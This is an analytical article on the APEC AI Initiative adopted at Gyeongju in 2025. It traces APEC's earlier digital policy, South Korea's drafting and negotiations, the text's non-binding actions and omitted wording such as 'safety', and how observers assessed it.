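# The APEC AI Initiative adopted at Gyeongju in 2025

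## What APEC is and what it had done on digital policy before 2025

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum in which 21 members around the Pacific work together on trade and economic policy. On 1 November 2025, at Gyeongju in South Korea, their leaders adopted the APEC Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026–2030). It is a voluntary agreement of a few pages on spreading the use of AI, building the skills it requires and attracting investment in data centres and power supply. APEC (2025) linked the Initiative to three earlier plans: the Internet and Digital Economy Roadmap of 2017, the Putrajaya Vision 2040 and the Aotearoa Plan of Action. Many of the arrangements for carrying out the Initiative come from the roadmap.

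APEC's *About us* traces the forum to a speech that Bob Hawke, then prime minister of Australia, gave in Seoul in January 1989. Ten months later, 12 members met in Canberra to found it. Six were from Southeast Asia (Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand), and the others were the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. China, Hong Kong and Taiwan joined in 1991, Mexico and Papua New Guinea in 1993, Chile in 1994, and Peru, Russia and Viet Nam in 1998. APEC calls its members "economies" because, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, they deal with one another as economic entities. The word also suits the membership of Hong Kong and Taiwan (which takes part as Chinese Taipei).

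APEC's 21 economies had 3 billion people and 61.6 percent of the world's real GDP in 2025, according to APEC statistics in Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026). CGTN's *APEC's share in the world* (2023) puts their share of world trade at 47 percent. Both the United States and China are members, which gives an APEC text on AI unusual reach but limits what it can contain.

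### How APEC decides, and what a decision is worth

APEC decides by consensus, a rule that goes back to the Seoul Declaration of 1991, so any economy can block wording it dislikes. Members take on no treaty obligations, according to MITI's *Consensus*, a page from Malaysia's trade ministry, so nobody can punish an economy for ignoring what it agreed to.

APEC's *How we work* describes an organisation with several levels. Leaders meet once a year and give direction. Foreign and trade ministers also meet yearly, and ministers for energy, finance, education and other fields meet separately. Senior officials meet several times a year to coordinate the work programme, oversee the committees and prepare recommendations for ministers and leaders. Working groups of officials and experts carry out studies, exchange experience and provide capacity building (training and advice that help a member do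 something it cannot yet do well). Businesses advise APEC through the APEC Business Advisory Council (ABAC), which includes senior business people from all 21 economies. ABAC writes a yearly report of recommendations and, according to APEC (2013), meets the leaders in person each year.

A different economy hosts APEC each year and nominates the chair of the main meetings. South Korea hosted in 2025. On the day the leaders adopted the Initiative, APEC (2025) listed China as host for 2026, Viet Nam for 2027, Mexico for 2028 and Singapore for 2030, but no host for 2029. The Initiative will therefore run under several chairs, and its final review falls in 2030, Singapore's year.

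APEC has a small budget. Its member economies contribute a total of USD 5 million a year, an average of less than USD 250,000 each, to fund both the Secretariat in Singapore and projects. They also make voluntary contributions and pay for the meetings they host. A budget of this size can fund workshops and reports, but not data centres.

The leaders' yearly declaration can't be enforced, but it matters because it serves as an instruction to officials. It sets APEC's priorities for the following year, and ministers, senior officials and working groups then spend that year launching and tracking projects. APEC (2021) made a larger claim, that voluntary discussion "leads to commitments and policy action". This is APEC's own promotional claim, and its privacy rules are a fair test of it.

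### Electronic commerce and privacy

APEC's early digital work focused on internet access and online trade. In 2000 it set a goal of tripling the number of people in the region with internet access by 2005, and in 2010 its telecommunications ministers set a goal of access to next-generation broadband by 2020. An Electronic Commerce Steering Group oversaw the work on online trade.

On privacy, ministers endorsed a common framework in 2004 and an updated version in 2016. According to the page of APEC's *Digital Economy Steering Group*, the framework led to a 2010 arrangement for privacy regulators to share information and help one another with cross-border cases. In November 2011 leaders issued a directive to implement the Cross-Border Privacy Rules system, which also grew out of the framework. A company seeking certification submits its privacy policies and practices to a recognised outside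 assessor, which checks them against one set of rules based on the framework. The system gives economies with different privacy laws a shared minimum standard for personal data that moves between them.

The leaders' directive did lead to a working scheme, backed by regulators and checkers, but its coverage stayed partial. Some fourteen years later, APEC counted nine economies that had aligned their privacy laws with the framework: Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States. China, Indonesia and Viet Nam are not on the list. Only Singapore and the United States had joined a companion scheme, created in 2015, for firms that process data on behalf of others. Only willing economies took part, and one should expect roughly the same of a voluntary agreement on AI.

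### The roadmap of 2017

The APEC Internet and Digital Economy Roadmap (AIDER) is the plan that matters most for the Initiative. Work on it began in 2014, when leaders endorsed an initiative on the internet economy and told ministers and officials to take the subject further. APEC set up a temporary steering group in 2015, senior officials agreed to a consultation paper in 2016, and the group finished the roadmap's text in October 2017 (APEC, 2017, introduction).

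China and the United States co-convened the drafting group, with China in the lead and eight other economies taking part, according to a delegation report by the Government of Taiwan. The report records that in May 2017 Russia wanted to discuss the draft line by line, Taiwan wanted to settle the list of key areas first, and the United States proposed a compromise.

Members disagreed about the wording on data. In the working draft of 15 May (APEC, 2017), the heading on cross-border data flows still had brackets, which mark unsettled wording. China's initials were on the brackets around "Assurance of", and Viet Nam's were on those around a phrase that limited the flows to digital trade and business activities. The final heading refers to "facilitating the free flow of information and data" and, in the same line, to respect for domestic laws and regulations. The heading on trade also softened,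 from facilitating digital trade in the draft to "advancing cooperation" on it in the final text.

The result has eleven focus areas:

1. digital infrastructure
2. interoperability (systems that work with one another)
3. universal broadband access
4. government policy that takes in every relevant ministry
5. cooperation between regulators
6. innovation and the adoption of new technologies
7. trust and security
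8. data flows
9. measurement of the digital economy
10. inclusion
11. e-commerce and digital trade

Each section of the roadmap offers a paragraph or two of encouragement and sets no new targets or deadlines. APEC called the roadmap a "living document" and left senior officials to monitor progress.

APEC set up a permanent body for this work, the Digital Economy Steering Group (DESG), in 2018, when Papua New Guinea was host. Leaders welcomed it in APEC's *Action Agenda for the Digital Economy*. The DESG took over the work of the temporary group and the old electronic commerce group. It meets twice a year and reports annually to senior officials on AIDER. In November 2020 it adopted a work programme for 2020 to 2025 that split AIDER's eleven areas into narrower priorities and collected projects from across APEC under each. The Telecommunications and Information Working Group (TELWG), which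 deals with networks, broadband and their regulation, also works on AIDER. In their August 2025 statement, the digital and AI ministers credited both groups with "crucial roles in advancing AIDER" (APEC, 2025). Both groups now hold the Initiative's yearly progress review.

### The Putrajaya Vision and the Aotearoa Plan

In November 2020, at a meeting hosted by Malaysia, leaders adopted the Putrajaya Vision 2040, a short statement of APEC's goals for the next twenty years. The Vision lists three "economic drivers": trade and investment; innovation and digitalisation; and strong, secure and inclusive growth (APEC, 2020). On digitalisation, leaders undertook to strengthen digital infrastructure, narrow the digital divide, and cooperate on data flows and on trust in digital transactions. AIDER already covered all of this, but the Vision made digital policy one of the forum's main purposes, alongside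 trade.

The Aotearoa Plan of Action, which leaders endorsed in 2021 (Aotearoa is the Māori name for New Zealand, that year's host), breaks the Vision into objectives with individual and collective actions. Its instruction on digital policy was largely to implement AIDER. Under the rules reproduced in a 2025 evaluation (APEC, 2025), each economy was to showcase some actions of its own choosing by the end of 2023 and to update APEC every two years. An economy may add or remove actions when it reports, which makes it hard to fail. Committees evaluate overall progress every two years with help from APEC's Policy Support Unit.

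Five years after the Putrajaya Vision was adopted, Malaysia, which had hosted APEC that year, was still calling for it to produce practical digital cooperation. Its foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, listed clear and ethical AI rules among three priorities for that cooperation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia calls on Apec to turn Putrajaya Vision into practical digital cooperation* (2025).

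### What APEC had said about AI

Neither AIDER nor the Vision contains the words "artificial intelligence", and nor does the leaders' Golden Gate Declaration of November 2023, issued a year after ChatGPT came out. The declaration's closest references to AI were "emerging technologies", one item in a list of AIDER topics, and a promise to "welcome a continued international discussion on governance for digital technology" (APEC, 2023). In the same month, APEC's business advisory body issued a statement on AI, citing a "need to weigh opportunity, responsibility and security" (ABAC, 2023).

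By November 2024, when Peru was host, APEC leaders were using the term "AI". They recognised it as "a key tool for innovation" and for sustainable growth, according to the National Center for APEC's *2024 APEC Leaders Week Readout* (2024). Ministers were more guarded. In their 2024 joint statement, they commended the year's exchanges on "the benefits and challenges of Artificial Intelligence (AI)" and looked forward to "furthering these dialogues". A year before Gyeongju, APEC's common policy on AI consisted mostly of continued discussion.

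### AIDER and the Initiative compared

Much of the Initiative repeats AIDER, with AI in place of the internet. A side-by-side comparison makes the differences easier to see.

| Subject | AIDER (2017) | The Initiative (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Networks and broadband, with pro-investment policies | Data centres, cloud services and networks, plus power sources and grids |
| Skills | Digital literacy and workforce skills, under inclusion | A goal of its own, with actions for public servants, businesses, workers and consumers |
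| Data flows | A focus area: free flow within domestic law, with privacy protection | No action; data figures only as a demand on infrastructure |
| Inclusion | Women, disadvantaged groups, small firms, many languages | "All", people who face barriers to AI, small firms, local languages and cultures |
| Regulation | Cooperation on regulatory approaches | Voluntary exchange of policies and best practices |
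| Measurement | Better common statistics | Voluntary reviews by each economy of its own AI readiness |
| E-commerce and digital trade | A focus area | Absent |
| Duration | Open-ended | 2026 to 2030 |

The Initiative's clearest addition is energy. The 2017 digital roadmap did not cover power stations, while much of one of the Initiative's three goals concerns the electricity and buildings that AI needs. The readiness reviews are also new, as is the Asia-Pacific AI Center, which South Korea undertook to set up and fund itself. The Initiative also has a closing date, which makes its results slightly easier to judge.

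The omission of data flows is surprising because AI systems depend on data, but the 2017 dispute may partly explain it. AIDER remains in force despite the omission, and UDLAP's *2025 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025) reported that ministers reaffirmed it in August 2025. Officials who want APEC's agreed position on moving personal data across borders have to look in AIDER and the privacy rules.

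### What AIDER had produced by 2025

The Initiative's results will go into the DESG's annual report on AIDER. APEC's *Digital Economy Steering Group 2024 Report* (2024) counted 115 initiatives in 23 APEC groups for that year. Of these, 27 were on inclusion, 12 on e-commerce and digital trade, nine on uses of technology for sustainability, and few on data flows.

Most of the entries are workshops, studies and round tables. Some produced something officials can use, such as a toolkit on licensing low-orbit satellite internet services. Others fit their heading only loosely. Under digital infrastructure, the DESG listed workshops on electronic shipping documents and on tracing timber, a conference on rural public transport, and a symposium on sustainable cities. The priority of encouraging investment in digital infrastructure seems to have had no project of its own, which is a discouraging precedent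 for the AI Initiative, whose third goal centres on investment. AI had also begun to appear in APEC's work by August 2024, when APEC groups held workshops on public-private partnerships in AI and on how AI affects professional qualifications.

The report tallies activity but does not show whether any economy changed a law or a budget afterwards. APEC's 2025 evaluation under the Aotearoa Plan, which covers conditions in the region, found that internet use rose from 74.6 to 80.4 percent between 2021 and 2023, while the average monthly price of fixed broadband fell from USD 27.73 to USD 24.85. Fast mobile networks covered 98.6 percent of the population. Fixed broadband lagged, at 33.9 subscriptions per 100 people, and trade in information and communications goods declined.

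The evaluation does not show how much APEC contributed to the gains across the plan. Phone companies and governments would have extended their networks in those years anyway, and the evaluation has no comparison that would separate APEC's contribution from theirs. APEC nevertheless read the gains as a sign that coordinated policy was "beginning to yield tangible results". Better measurement, one of AIDER's eleven focus areas, might help with this, but it drew only one project in 2024, the fewest of any area. It also had the fewest in 2023.

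## How South Korea drafted the Initiative and won agreement

South Korea's first proposals for AI in APEC emphasised safety and technical standards. In Lima on 15 November 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose country would host APEC next, told the APEC Business Advisory Council that a South Korean AI safety institute would promote safe AI across the region. He also proposed an APEC AI Standards Forum to build common standards and certification for AI in industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon, at 'APEC Business Advisory Council Dialogue'*. Neither proposal appears in the text leaders adopted a year later.

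### AI becomes a priority, and the government changes

The negotiating year opened in Gyeongju with the first senior officials' meeting, which Ambassador Yoon Seong-mee chaired and which ended on 9 March 2025. South Korea proposed two main results for the year, one on AI and one on ageing and shrinking populations. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Key APEC Deliverables for 2025* (2025), described the AI proposal as "guiding principles" for using the technology inclusively and sustainably. South Korea's slides for the meeting, published by Taiwan's National Development Council, instead mention an "Artificial Intelligence roadmap", so the form of the document was probably still undecided.

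Yoon Seong-mee and Lee Ji-yoon, who represented South Korea as its senior official, also held separate talks with eleven delegations, including the United States, China and Russia. They met jointly with Peru and China because those economies hosted APEC immediately before and after South Korea. China's early support was useful because it would chair APEC during the Initiative's first year.

All this happened during a political crisis. President Yoon had declared martial law on 3 December 2024, less than three weeks after his speech in Lima, and his impeachment trial was under way while the delegates met. The ambassador said no delegation had asked her about it, according to *APEC preparations unaffected by impeachment crisis* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2025). The Constitutional Court removed the president in April, and Lee Jae Myung won the election of 3 June. Yoon Seong-mee chaired the senior officials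 under both presidents.

The change of president seems to have affected the Initiative's presentation more than its content. Senior officials discussed the proposal in Jeju in mid-May, three weeks before the election. In its report on that meeting, APEC (2025) listed the proposal's contents as a shared outlook, capacity building and investment in "sustainable AI infrastructure", which correspond closely to the three goals of the final text.

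President Lee himself contributed the slogan "AI Basic Society". On 1 November he told the other leaders that it meant a society in which all of humanity benefits equally from technological progress, according to Seong (2025), in *President Lee*. His office said the Initiative reflected this idea, though the phrase does not appear in the text. The closest wording is in the goal on skills, which mentions laying the foundation for "a society where everyone benefits from technological advancements".

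### The ministers' statement in Incheon

On 4 August Bae Kyunghoon, South Korea's minister of science and ICT, chaired APEC's first meeting of digital and AI ministers. All 21 economies took part. The United States sent the director of the White House science office, and China sent a vice minister of industry and information technology. Officials had worked on the ministers' statement since February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Adoption of Asia-Pacific AI and Digital Ministerial Declaration for Sustainable Growth*. One of the three sessions covered safety, including deepfakes and disinformation.

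Bae told reporters afterwards that differing policy priorities and geopolitical differences had made the statement hard to agree on, but he did not say which economies he meant, according to The Asia Business Daily. Some delegations also gave their views on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, which South Korea kept out of the ministers' text by covering them in a separate chair's statement (APEC, 2025).

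The ministers' statement covers digital technology in general and was not a draft of the Initiative, which the ministers commended as work still under way. But whole phrases from one text reappear in the other, so the differences between them are informative.

| Subject | Ministers in Incheon, August 2025 | Leaders in Gyeongju, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities to secure | "safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" | "security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" |
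| Risk | "mitigate risks"; "risk management strategies" | No mention of risk; a reference to "addressing challenges" |
| Fairness | "trust, safety, fairness and confidence" | Absent |
| Data | Demand for data, and cooperation on "facilitating the flow of data" | Demand for data only |
| Infrastructure | "high quality, affordable, and resilient communications infrastructure" | Adds "secure", "AI infrastructure", power sources and grids |
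| Room for each economy | "the specific needs of individual economies" | "different approaches to their respective AI policies" |
| Asia-Pacific AI Center | Absent | Present, "self-funded and independently operated by Korea" |

As the first row shows, the leaders kept the ministers' list in the same order but dropped its first word, "safety," which appears nowhere in the Initiative. The published texts do not show whether anyone objected to the word.

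The word "inclusive" had disappeared earlier. South Korea used it for its proposal in March, as did APEC in May. By August it appeared only in the title of an older APEC plan on women and growth, and the Initiative does not contain it. The drafters wrote "for all" and "resilient" where one would expect "inclusive" and "sustainable". Officials kept using the old wording in public. On 27 October, five days before adoption, APEC (2025) described the proposal as a way to build "inclusive, innovation-driven growth".

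In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, given the day after the ministers met, White House science director Michael Kratsios (2025) offered APEC economies packages of American chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications, with federal loans and guarantees to help pay for them. He described the alternative as a "European model of fear and overregulation" and rejected "global governance and technocratic control". Given that position, an APEC text with common rules for AI would have had little chance of agreement, while one on adoption, skills and investment suited the United States quite well.

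### The finance ministers' Incheon Plan

South Korea also brought AI into APEC's work on finance. On 21 October, Koo Yun-cheol, deputy prime minister and finance minister, led the finance ministers' meeting in Incheon, which adopted a five-year roadmap called the Incheon Plan. The plan replaced the 2015 Cebu Action Plan, and its four pillars are innovation, finance, fiscal policy and inclusiveness. AI was on the finance ministers' formal agenda for the first time, according to Financial News' *APEC Finance Ministers Adopt Five-Year ‘Incheon Plan’ Roadmap* (2025).

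The Incheon Plan includes expanding AI infrastructure, training AI specialists and partnerships between governments and companies. These measures overlap a good deal with the Initiative. Finance ministries have more influence over public investment than telecommunications officials do, so the finance ministers' work is also worth checking for action on the Initiative's investment goal.

### The last week

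Yoon Seong-mee chaired the concluding senior officials' meeting in Gyeongju from 27 October. South Korea's Cho Hyun and Yeo Han-koo then chaired the meeting of foreign and trade ministers, which ended on 30 October without a joint statement. Jiji Press' *APEC Ministers Wrap Up Talks without Joint Statement* (2025) attributed the failure to difficulties over free trade and "artificial intelligence management". That single phrase is the best evidence of a late dispute about AI wording, but it is weak evidence because the article names no economy and quotes no disputed sentence.

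The disagreement over trade is much better documented. A year earlier in Peru, leaders had affirmed support for a rules-based trading system with the World Trade Organization (WTO) "at its core". The Gyeongju Declaration, the general statement that leaders adopted alongside the Initiative, does not mention the WTO. Jiji Press' *APEC Leaders Adopt Declaration without WTO Reference* (2025) attributed the omission to apparent strong opposition from the United States. President Lee said the main dispute was whether to include a chapter on trade and investment at all, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2025).

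The Asia Business Daily's *Significance of Presenting a Comprehensive Direction for Cooperation on Global Economic Issues* reported that the talks ran until 7:30 a.m. on 1 November. Negotiators compromised by leaving the WTO out of the leaders' declaration and putting it in the joint statement, which the foreign and trade ministers adopted the same day, two days late. South Korea's presidential office credited the all-night talks with producing all three leaders' documents, including the Initiative. But The Korea Times' *APEC leaders adopt Gyeongju Declaration* (2025) and President Lee both tied the prolonged negotiations to the wording on trade and investment. AI did not prolong the talks and was, if anything, the easier subject. Yoo (2025) read the summit that way in *APEC summit embraces AI, people-centered issues as bridge over tariff divides*.

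Donald Trump spoke at the business summit in Gyeongju on 29 October, met Xi Jinping the next day and left the country before the leaders' meeting began. Casey Mace, the American senior official for APEC, attributed his early departure to scheduling and called the two-day visit a "signal of the US's commitment", according to VOV World's *US reiterates commitment to APEC* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took Trump's place when leaders adopted the documents. Financial News' *‘Gyeongju Declaration’ Omits Multilateral Free Trade Language* (2025) reported that Trump's absence had made the declaration harder to draft, but that his meeting with Xi had helped to avert a clash over it.

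Xi stayed, argued for free trade and multilateralism, and promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the close of the meeting, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *South Korea’s Policy Progress from APEC 2025*. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organization in Shanghai that July, and it did not yet exist when Xi spoke. A new world body is close to the opposite of what Kratsios had asked for in August. The Initiative endorses neither position. Leaders wrote that it "complements the work of appropriate specialized international organizations", without naming any. China's requests during the drafting are not on the public record in the way the American position is.

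### What South Korea's choices cost

South Korea focused the Initiative on growth, skills and investment, subjects on which the United States, China and Papua New Guinea could all agree. Winning that agreement meant leaving out any common position on regulation. Orta (2025), in *How South Korea advanced its trade and technology agenda*, noted that the Initiative does not address regulation, unlike the European Union's AI Act or earlier declarations by the G7 group of rich democracies. The Initiative also gives no regional guidance on deepfakes, although ministers had discussed them in August.

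The clause on "different approaches" made the text safe for everyone to accept. Economies with strict AI laws and those with none can both support the Initiative without changing anything. But this also leaves a reviewer in 2030 with no shared policy standard for comparing them.

The arrangement for the Asia-Pacific AI Center required no money from the other economies or from APEC, whose small budget could not have funded it. The other economies promised very little in return. Leaders "acknowledge" South Korea's decision to set up the centre, along with "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies", which leaves room for rival centres. No other economy has to send trainees, share information or contribute money if South Korea's budget shrinks. South Korea keeps full control, but other economies may be less willing to accept a centre owned by one government as the region's.

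These trade-offs seem reasonable for a host that had eight months and needed consensus. A text that kept "safety" and "risk" might have been possible, since the United States and China had both accepted those words in Incheon, but it is impossible to know whether all members would still have agreed to it in the last week.

### Was this the first AI agreement with both the United States and China?

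In a release carried by Smart City Korea (2025), South Korea's presidential office called the Initiative "the first summit-level agreement on AI involving both the United States and China". Others broadened the claim. Jung (2025), in *APEC 2025 highlights S. Korea as global connector*, omitted "summit-level" and described it as the first AI agreement both powers had endorsed. Orta called it the "first documented agreement" endorsed by both.

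The broader versions are wrong. In November 2023 the United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement by 28 countries and the European Union to cooperate on the risks of the most advanced AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States led the March resolution and China the July one, and each co-sponsored the other's. South Korea's own science ministry had announced in August 2025 that the two countries had agreed in Incheon on the direction of AI policy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Senior Officials Including US White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*.

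Those cases are consistent with the presidential office's wording, because ministers, diplomats and other officials, rather than the presidents, acted for the two powers. The G20 summit in Osaka in June 2019 is harder to reconcile with it. Trump and Xi both attended, and the leaders' declaration committed them to a "human-centered approach to AI" and welcomed the G20 AI Principles, a non-binding set drawn from work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. That was a summit-level agreement on AI in any ordinary sense, six years before Gyeongju.

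Joe Biden and Xi also reached an understanding in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was narrow, and each government published its own account instead of a joint text. But it came from the two presidents in person and dealt with a graver matter than anything in the Initiative.

Financial News more cautiously called the Initiative the first "APEC-level" AI agreement to include both the United States and China. This is true but uninformative, because both belong to APEC and any first APEC agreement on AI would have included them. The Initiative also seems to be the first standalone document on AI that a multilateral leaders' summit adopted with the support of both countries, if Bessent counts as a leader. In Osaka, AI took up one part of a general declaration, and the principles came from ministers. Leaders issued a separate declaration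 on AI in Seoul in May 2024, but China was not among them, and the United States refused to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

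## What the text asks of member economies and how ambitious observers found it

The Initiative has six numbered paragraphs, and the fourth contains almost everything that a member economy could act on: twelve actions under three goals. Three broader objectives come before them:

1. economic growth, through AI innovation and "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems for all"
2. fuller participation by every economy in the changes that AI brings, through cooperation and capacity building
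3. wider development and use of AI, through energy, efficient technologies and investment in infrastructure

The goals follow the same order, with goal A covering strategy, goal B skills, and goal C AI infrastructure. The APEC AI Initiative rarely names who should carry out an action and never defines when one is complete, so the second and fourth columns of this table are inferences from the wording.

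| Action | Who would act | Operative verbs | What would show it done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.i Voluntary review | Each economy | Encourage | A published review of AI readiness and impact, with priorities |
| A.ii Stakeholder collaboration | APEC groups, governments, firms, researchers | Encourage, promote, explore | A joint project between firms or research bodies in different economies |
| A.iii Policy exchange | Governments | Promote, facilitate | A policy that one economy changed after studying another's |
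| A.iv Secure and reliable adoption | Governments | Continue efforts | Workforce or education policies that deal with the security and reliability of AI |
| B.i Public sector | Governments | Leverage, support, encourage | AI tools in use in public services; numbers of officials trained |
| B.ii Private sector | Governments, business groups | Share, support | Training for small firms, then a rise in their use of AI |
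| B.iii Workforce | Governments, employers | Encourage, share | Retraining schemes, with figures on how many trainees found work |
| B.iv Consumers | Governments | Support, encourage | Public courses; surveys of AI literacy and confidence |
| B.v Regional cooperation | All economies, and South Korea for its own centre | Leverage, explore, encourage, acknowledge | Courses open to other economies; AI tools in local languages |
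| C.i Public policy | Governments | Recognize, take appropriate measures | Spending on digital networks and data centres, and their energy use |
| C.ii Private sector | Companies, ABAC | Encourage, note | Private investment; AI in use on power grids |
| C.iii Investment collaboration | Governments, investors | Facilitate | A project that grew out of an APEC dialogue |

### How little the verbs require

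Seven of the Initiative's twelve actions use the word "encourage", and most of the others use "share", "support", "promote" or "facilitate". No action includes a sum of money, a numerical target or a date. The only dates in the text are for the Initiative's term and its progress reviews.

Under the Initiative, economies need only "encourage" AI readiness reviews, so a government can comply by recommending them on a web page, even if nobody ever carries one out. The evidence in the table's last column is therefore stricter than the text requires. A report that an economy "encouraged" retraining, with no further detail, would be accurate but nearly useless to a reviewer. Action A.iv is even easier, since governments can satisfy it by continuing their existing efforts.

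The firmest instruction, in C.i, is that economies "take appropriate measures to upgrade digital infrastructure". It is the only action that points governments towards building something, but each government decides which measures are appropriate. The action on private investment is limited to voluntary efforts by companies.

The energy wording is also loose. The third objective refers to "leveraging energy and efficient technologies", which may be a slip for "energy-efficient technologies" or may deliberately cover any source of power. Goal C mentions "power sources and grids" but no particular source. In the Gyeongju Declaration, adopted the same day, leaders acknowledged the "important role" of natural gas but merely noted "discussions on renewable energy" (APEC, 2025). An economy can build either gas plants or solar farms for its data centres and stay within both texts.

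NCAPEC, the American business association that deals with APEC, fairly described the Initiative as a "multi-year plan to coordinate APEC work on AI". Kayla Orta of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote of "cross-regional commitments", but "commitments" is too strong because the Initiative lists things to encourage.

### What a word search finds

The Initiative does not use the words "safety", "risk", "inclusive", "governance", "regulation", "privacy", "rights", "women" or "rural", all of which one would expect in an AI agreement. "Standards" occurs once, in the phrase "living standards". "Responsible" occurs once, in the action on consumers, where it describes how the public should use AI rather than how companies should build it.

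Other words in the Initiative serve a similar purpose. "Secure" appears four times, "trustworthiness" once, and "for all" six times, counting "for all segments of society". The most frequent adjective of this kind is "resilient", which appears nine times, always about growth or infrastructure.

These are imperfect substitutes for safety. Security usually means protection against attack or theft, while safety is broader, since a medical chatbot that hasn't been hacked can still give a patient dangerous advice. Reliability covers part of that gap, but an accurate system can also do harm, for example when a fraudster uses it. An economy that wants to report work on deepfakes or dangerous uses of AI has no action that clearly fits, though A.iv is the closest.

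The phrase "for all" has a different weakness. Although it excludes nobody, it doesn't identify any group whose progress an economy would have to measure. AIDER named women, but the Initiative mentions only "those facing barriers to accessing AI" and small firms. A government could report a rise in AI training without saying how many trainees were women or lived outside the capital.

The Initiative broke with APEC's earlier emphasis on women's participation and the environment. *Beyond western paradigms* (2025), a study from the Bennett School of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge, examined 72 APEC documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to late 2024 and presented attention to both as defining features of APEC's approach. Six months after its publication, leaders adopted a text that does not mention women and uses "sustainable" once, about investment.

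APEC officials were still using the earlier language in August 2025, when more than 100 policymakers and technical experts attended a conference on AI standards in Incheon and APEC (2025) announced that the forum was working to make the AI transformation "safe, inclusive and sustainable". Some newspapers later attributed words to the leaders' text that it does not contain. The Korea Times' *Gyeongju Declaration cements Korea’s leadership amid US-China rivalry* (2025) reported that leaders had framed AI as "both a risk and an opportunity" and had launched the Initiative to promote "safe, human-centered systems". The Initiative includes "human-centered" but not "safe", and the Gyeongju Declaration mentions risk only in a phrase about disaster management.

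Two of the three words reappeared within a year. Digital and AI ministers who met in Chengdu in July 2026 set a goal of a "safe, secure, reliable, trusted and resilient digital environment" and acknowledged risks including online scams and "the deliberate misuse of AI", according to APEC (2026). Their statement did not repeat the word "inclusive". The leaders' statement from Shenzhen that November, whose Chinese text appears in 川观新闻's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望*, also lists malicious misuse of AI among the risks that economies should address. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials in 2026, said members were focused on deploying AI safely, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

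Officials who are planning work on AI risks can cite APEC's Chengdu or Shenzhen statement for support, but not the Initiative.

### What poorer members get

Leaders made several allowances for economies with little AI of their own. Readiness reviews are to suit "each economy's stage of digital and AI development". Economies are to combine "expertise and resources" to close gaps in capacity. They are also to encourage projects that use local knowledge, culture and languages. The dialogue on investment is meant to help bridge digital divides. Richer economies do not have to pay for any of this, and South Korea, which plans an AI centre, is the only economy named as a provider of help.

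Papua New Guinea is a hard test for the Initiative because most of its people do not use the internet, while most people across APEC do. When the country hosted APEC in 2018, only about 13 percent of its people had reliable electricity, and Australia, Japan, New Zealand and the United States pledged to help it reach 70 percent by 2030. The Initiative ends in the same year, but unlike that pledge, it sets no numerical target or deadline for any member and names no donors.

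Under goal A, the government could review its own AI readiness at little cost. The review would probably give electricity and mobile coverage much higher priority than data centres. It might also identify a few uses of AI that work with weak connections, such as phone software for rural health workers. But completing the review would not entitle the government to any funding.

Policy exchange could save a small ministry a lot of work. Two days before the Initiative was adopted, Draudt-Véjares (2025) pointed out in *South Korea's APEC Moment* that most APEC economies lack the resources to develop their own AI frameworks. She thought South Korea's AI law and digital experience could offer smaller economies a "third path" beside those of Washington and Beijing. Under A.iii, officials in Port Moresby may study that law or, equally, American or Chinese policy. The Initiative recommends no model,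 so they would have to judge for themselves which parts suit a country with few AI developers and regulators.

Goal B has the most to offer Papua New Guinea. Its officials and teachers could attend courses abroad, including at the South Korean centre if it offers places. An AI speech tool in Tok Pisin, which many people share in a country with more than 800 languages, is the kind of project B.v encourages. Somebody would still have to collect the recordings and pay the developers, and the market is too small to attract most companies.

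Goal C would help the least, although the country most needs electricity and networks. The government would have to pay for the digital infrastructure upgrades in C.i from its own budget. C.iii provides a dialogue with investors, but investors in data centres look for dependable power and paying customers. A large data centre might even compete with homes for scarce electricity. At most, a minister could cite goal C when asking a development bank for a grid loan, but the bank would assess the loan on other grounds.

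The ministers' statement from Chengdu suits Papua New Guinea's connectivity needs better than the Initiative does, because it calls for "a particular focus" on networks in underserved, rural and remote areas. Papua New Guinea also won't be able to guide the Initiative as APEC chair, since it next hosts in 2033, three years after the final review.

### How observers judged it

Observers mostly wrote about the Gyeongju summit as a whole and focused more on trade and tariffs than on AI. Their comments on the Initiative were brief and mostly favorable.

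Orta made the most specific observation, noting the absence of regulation in both the initiative and the technology deal that South Korea signed with the United States that week. Her comparison with the European Union's AI Act is unfair, because the European Union can pass laws and APEC cannot. The G7 comparison is stronger, because G7 declarations on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI are also voluntary, which suggests that a non-binding text can at least state what careful AI development involves. But the G7 does not include China, and Orta did not treat the omission from the APEC text as a failure. She considered the summit a success for South Korean diplomacy.

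Tom Ramage of the Korea Economic Institute concluded that agreement on AI, ageing populations and trade "affirmed that multilateralism is still useful at building dialogue between leaders". The Washington-based institute receives South Korean state funding and is registered under American law as an agent of the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy, a public corporation that South Korea's government established, so its favourable verdict on a summit that South Korea hosted is weak evidence. But Ramage also warned that the absence of an American leader gave China room to advance its own projects through APEC.

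Eunjung Lim, a professor at Kongju National University in South Korea, went further in *When Diplomacy Still Works*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. She called the summit a template for "realistic multilateralism" and argued that in difficult times "modest successes carry significance". That is a reasonable view of the diplomacy, but her reading of the AI text is harder to accept. She took it as a sign that governments now see AI as "a core governance issue" and no longer merely as a tool for productivity. The Initiative does not contain the word "governance", and its opening paragraph is about innovation, productivity and growth.

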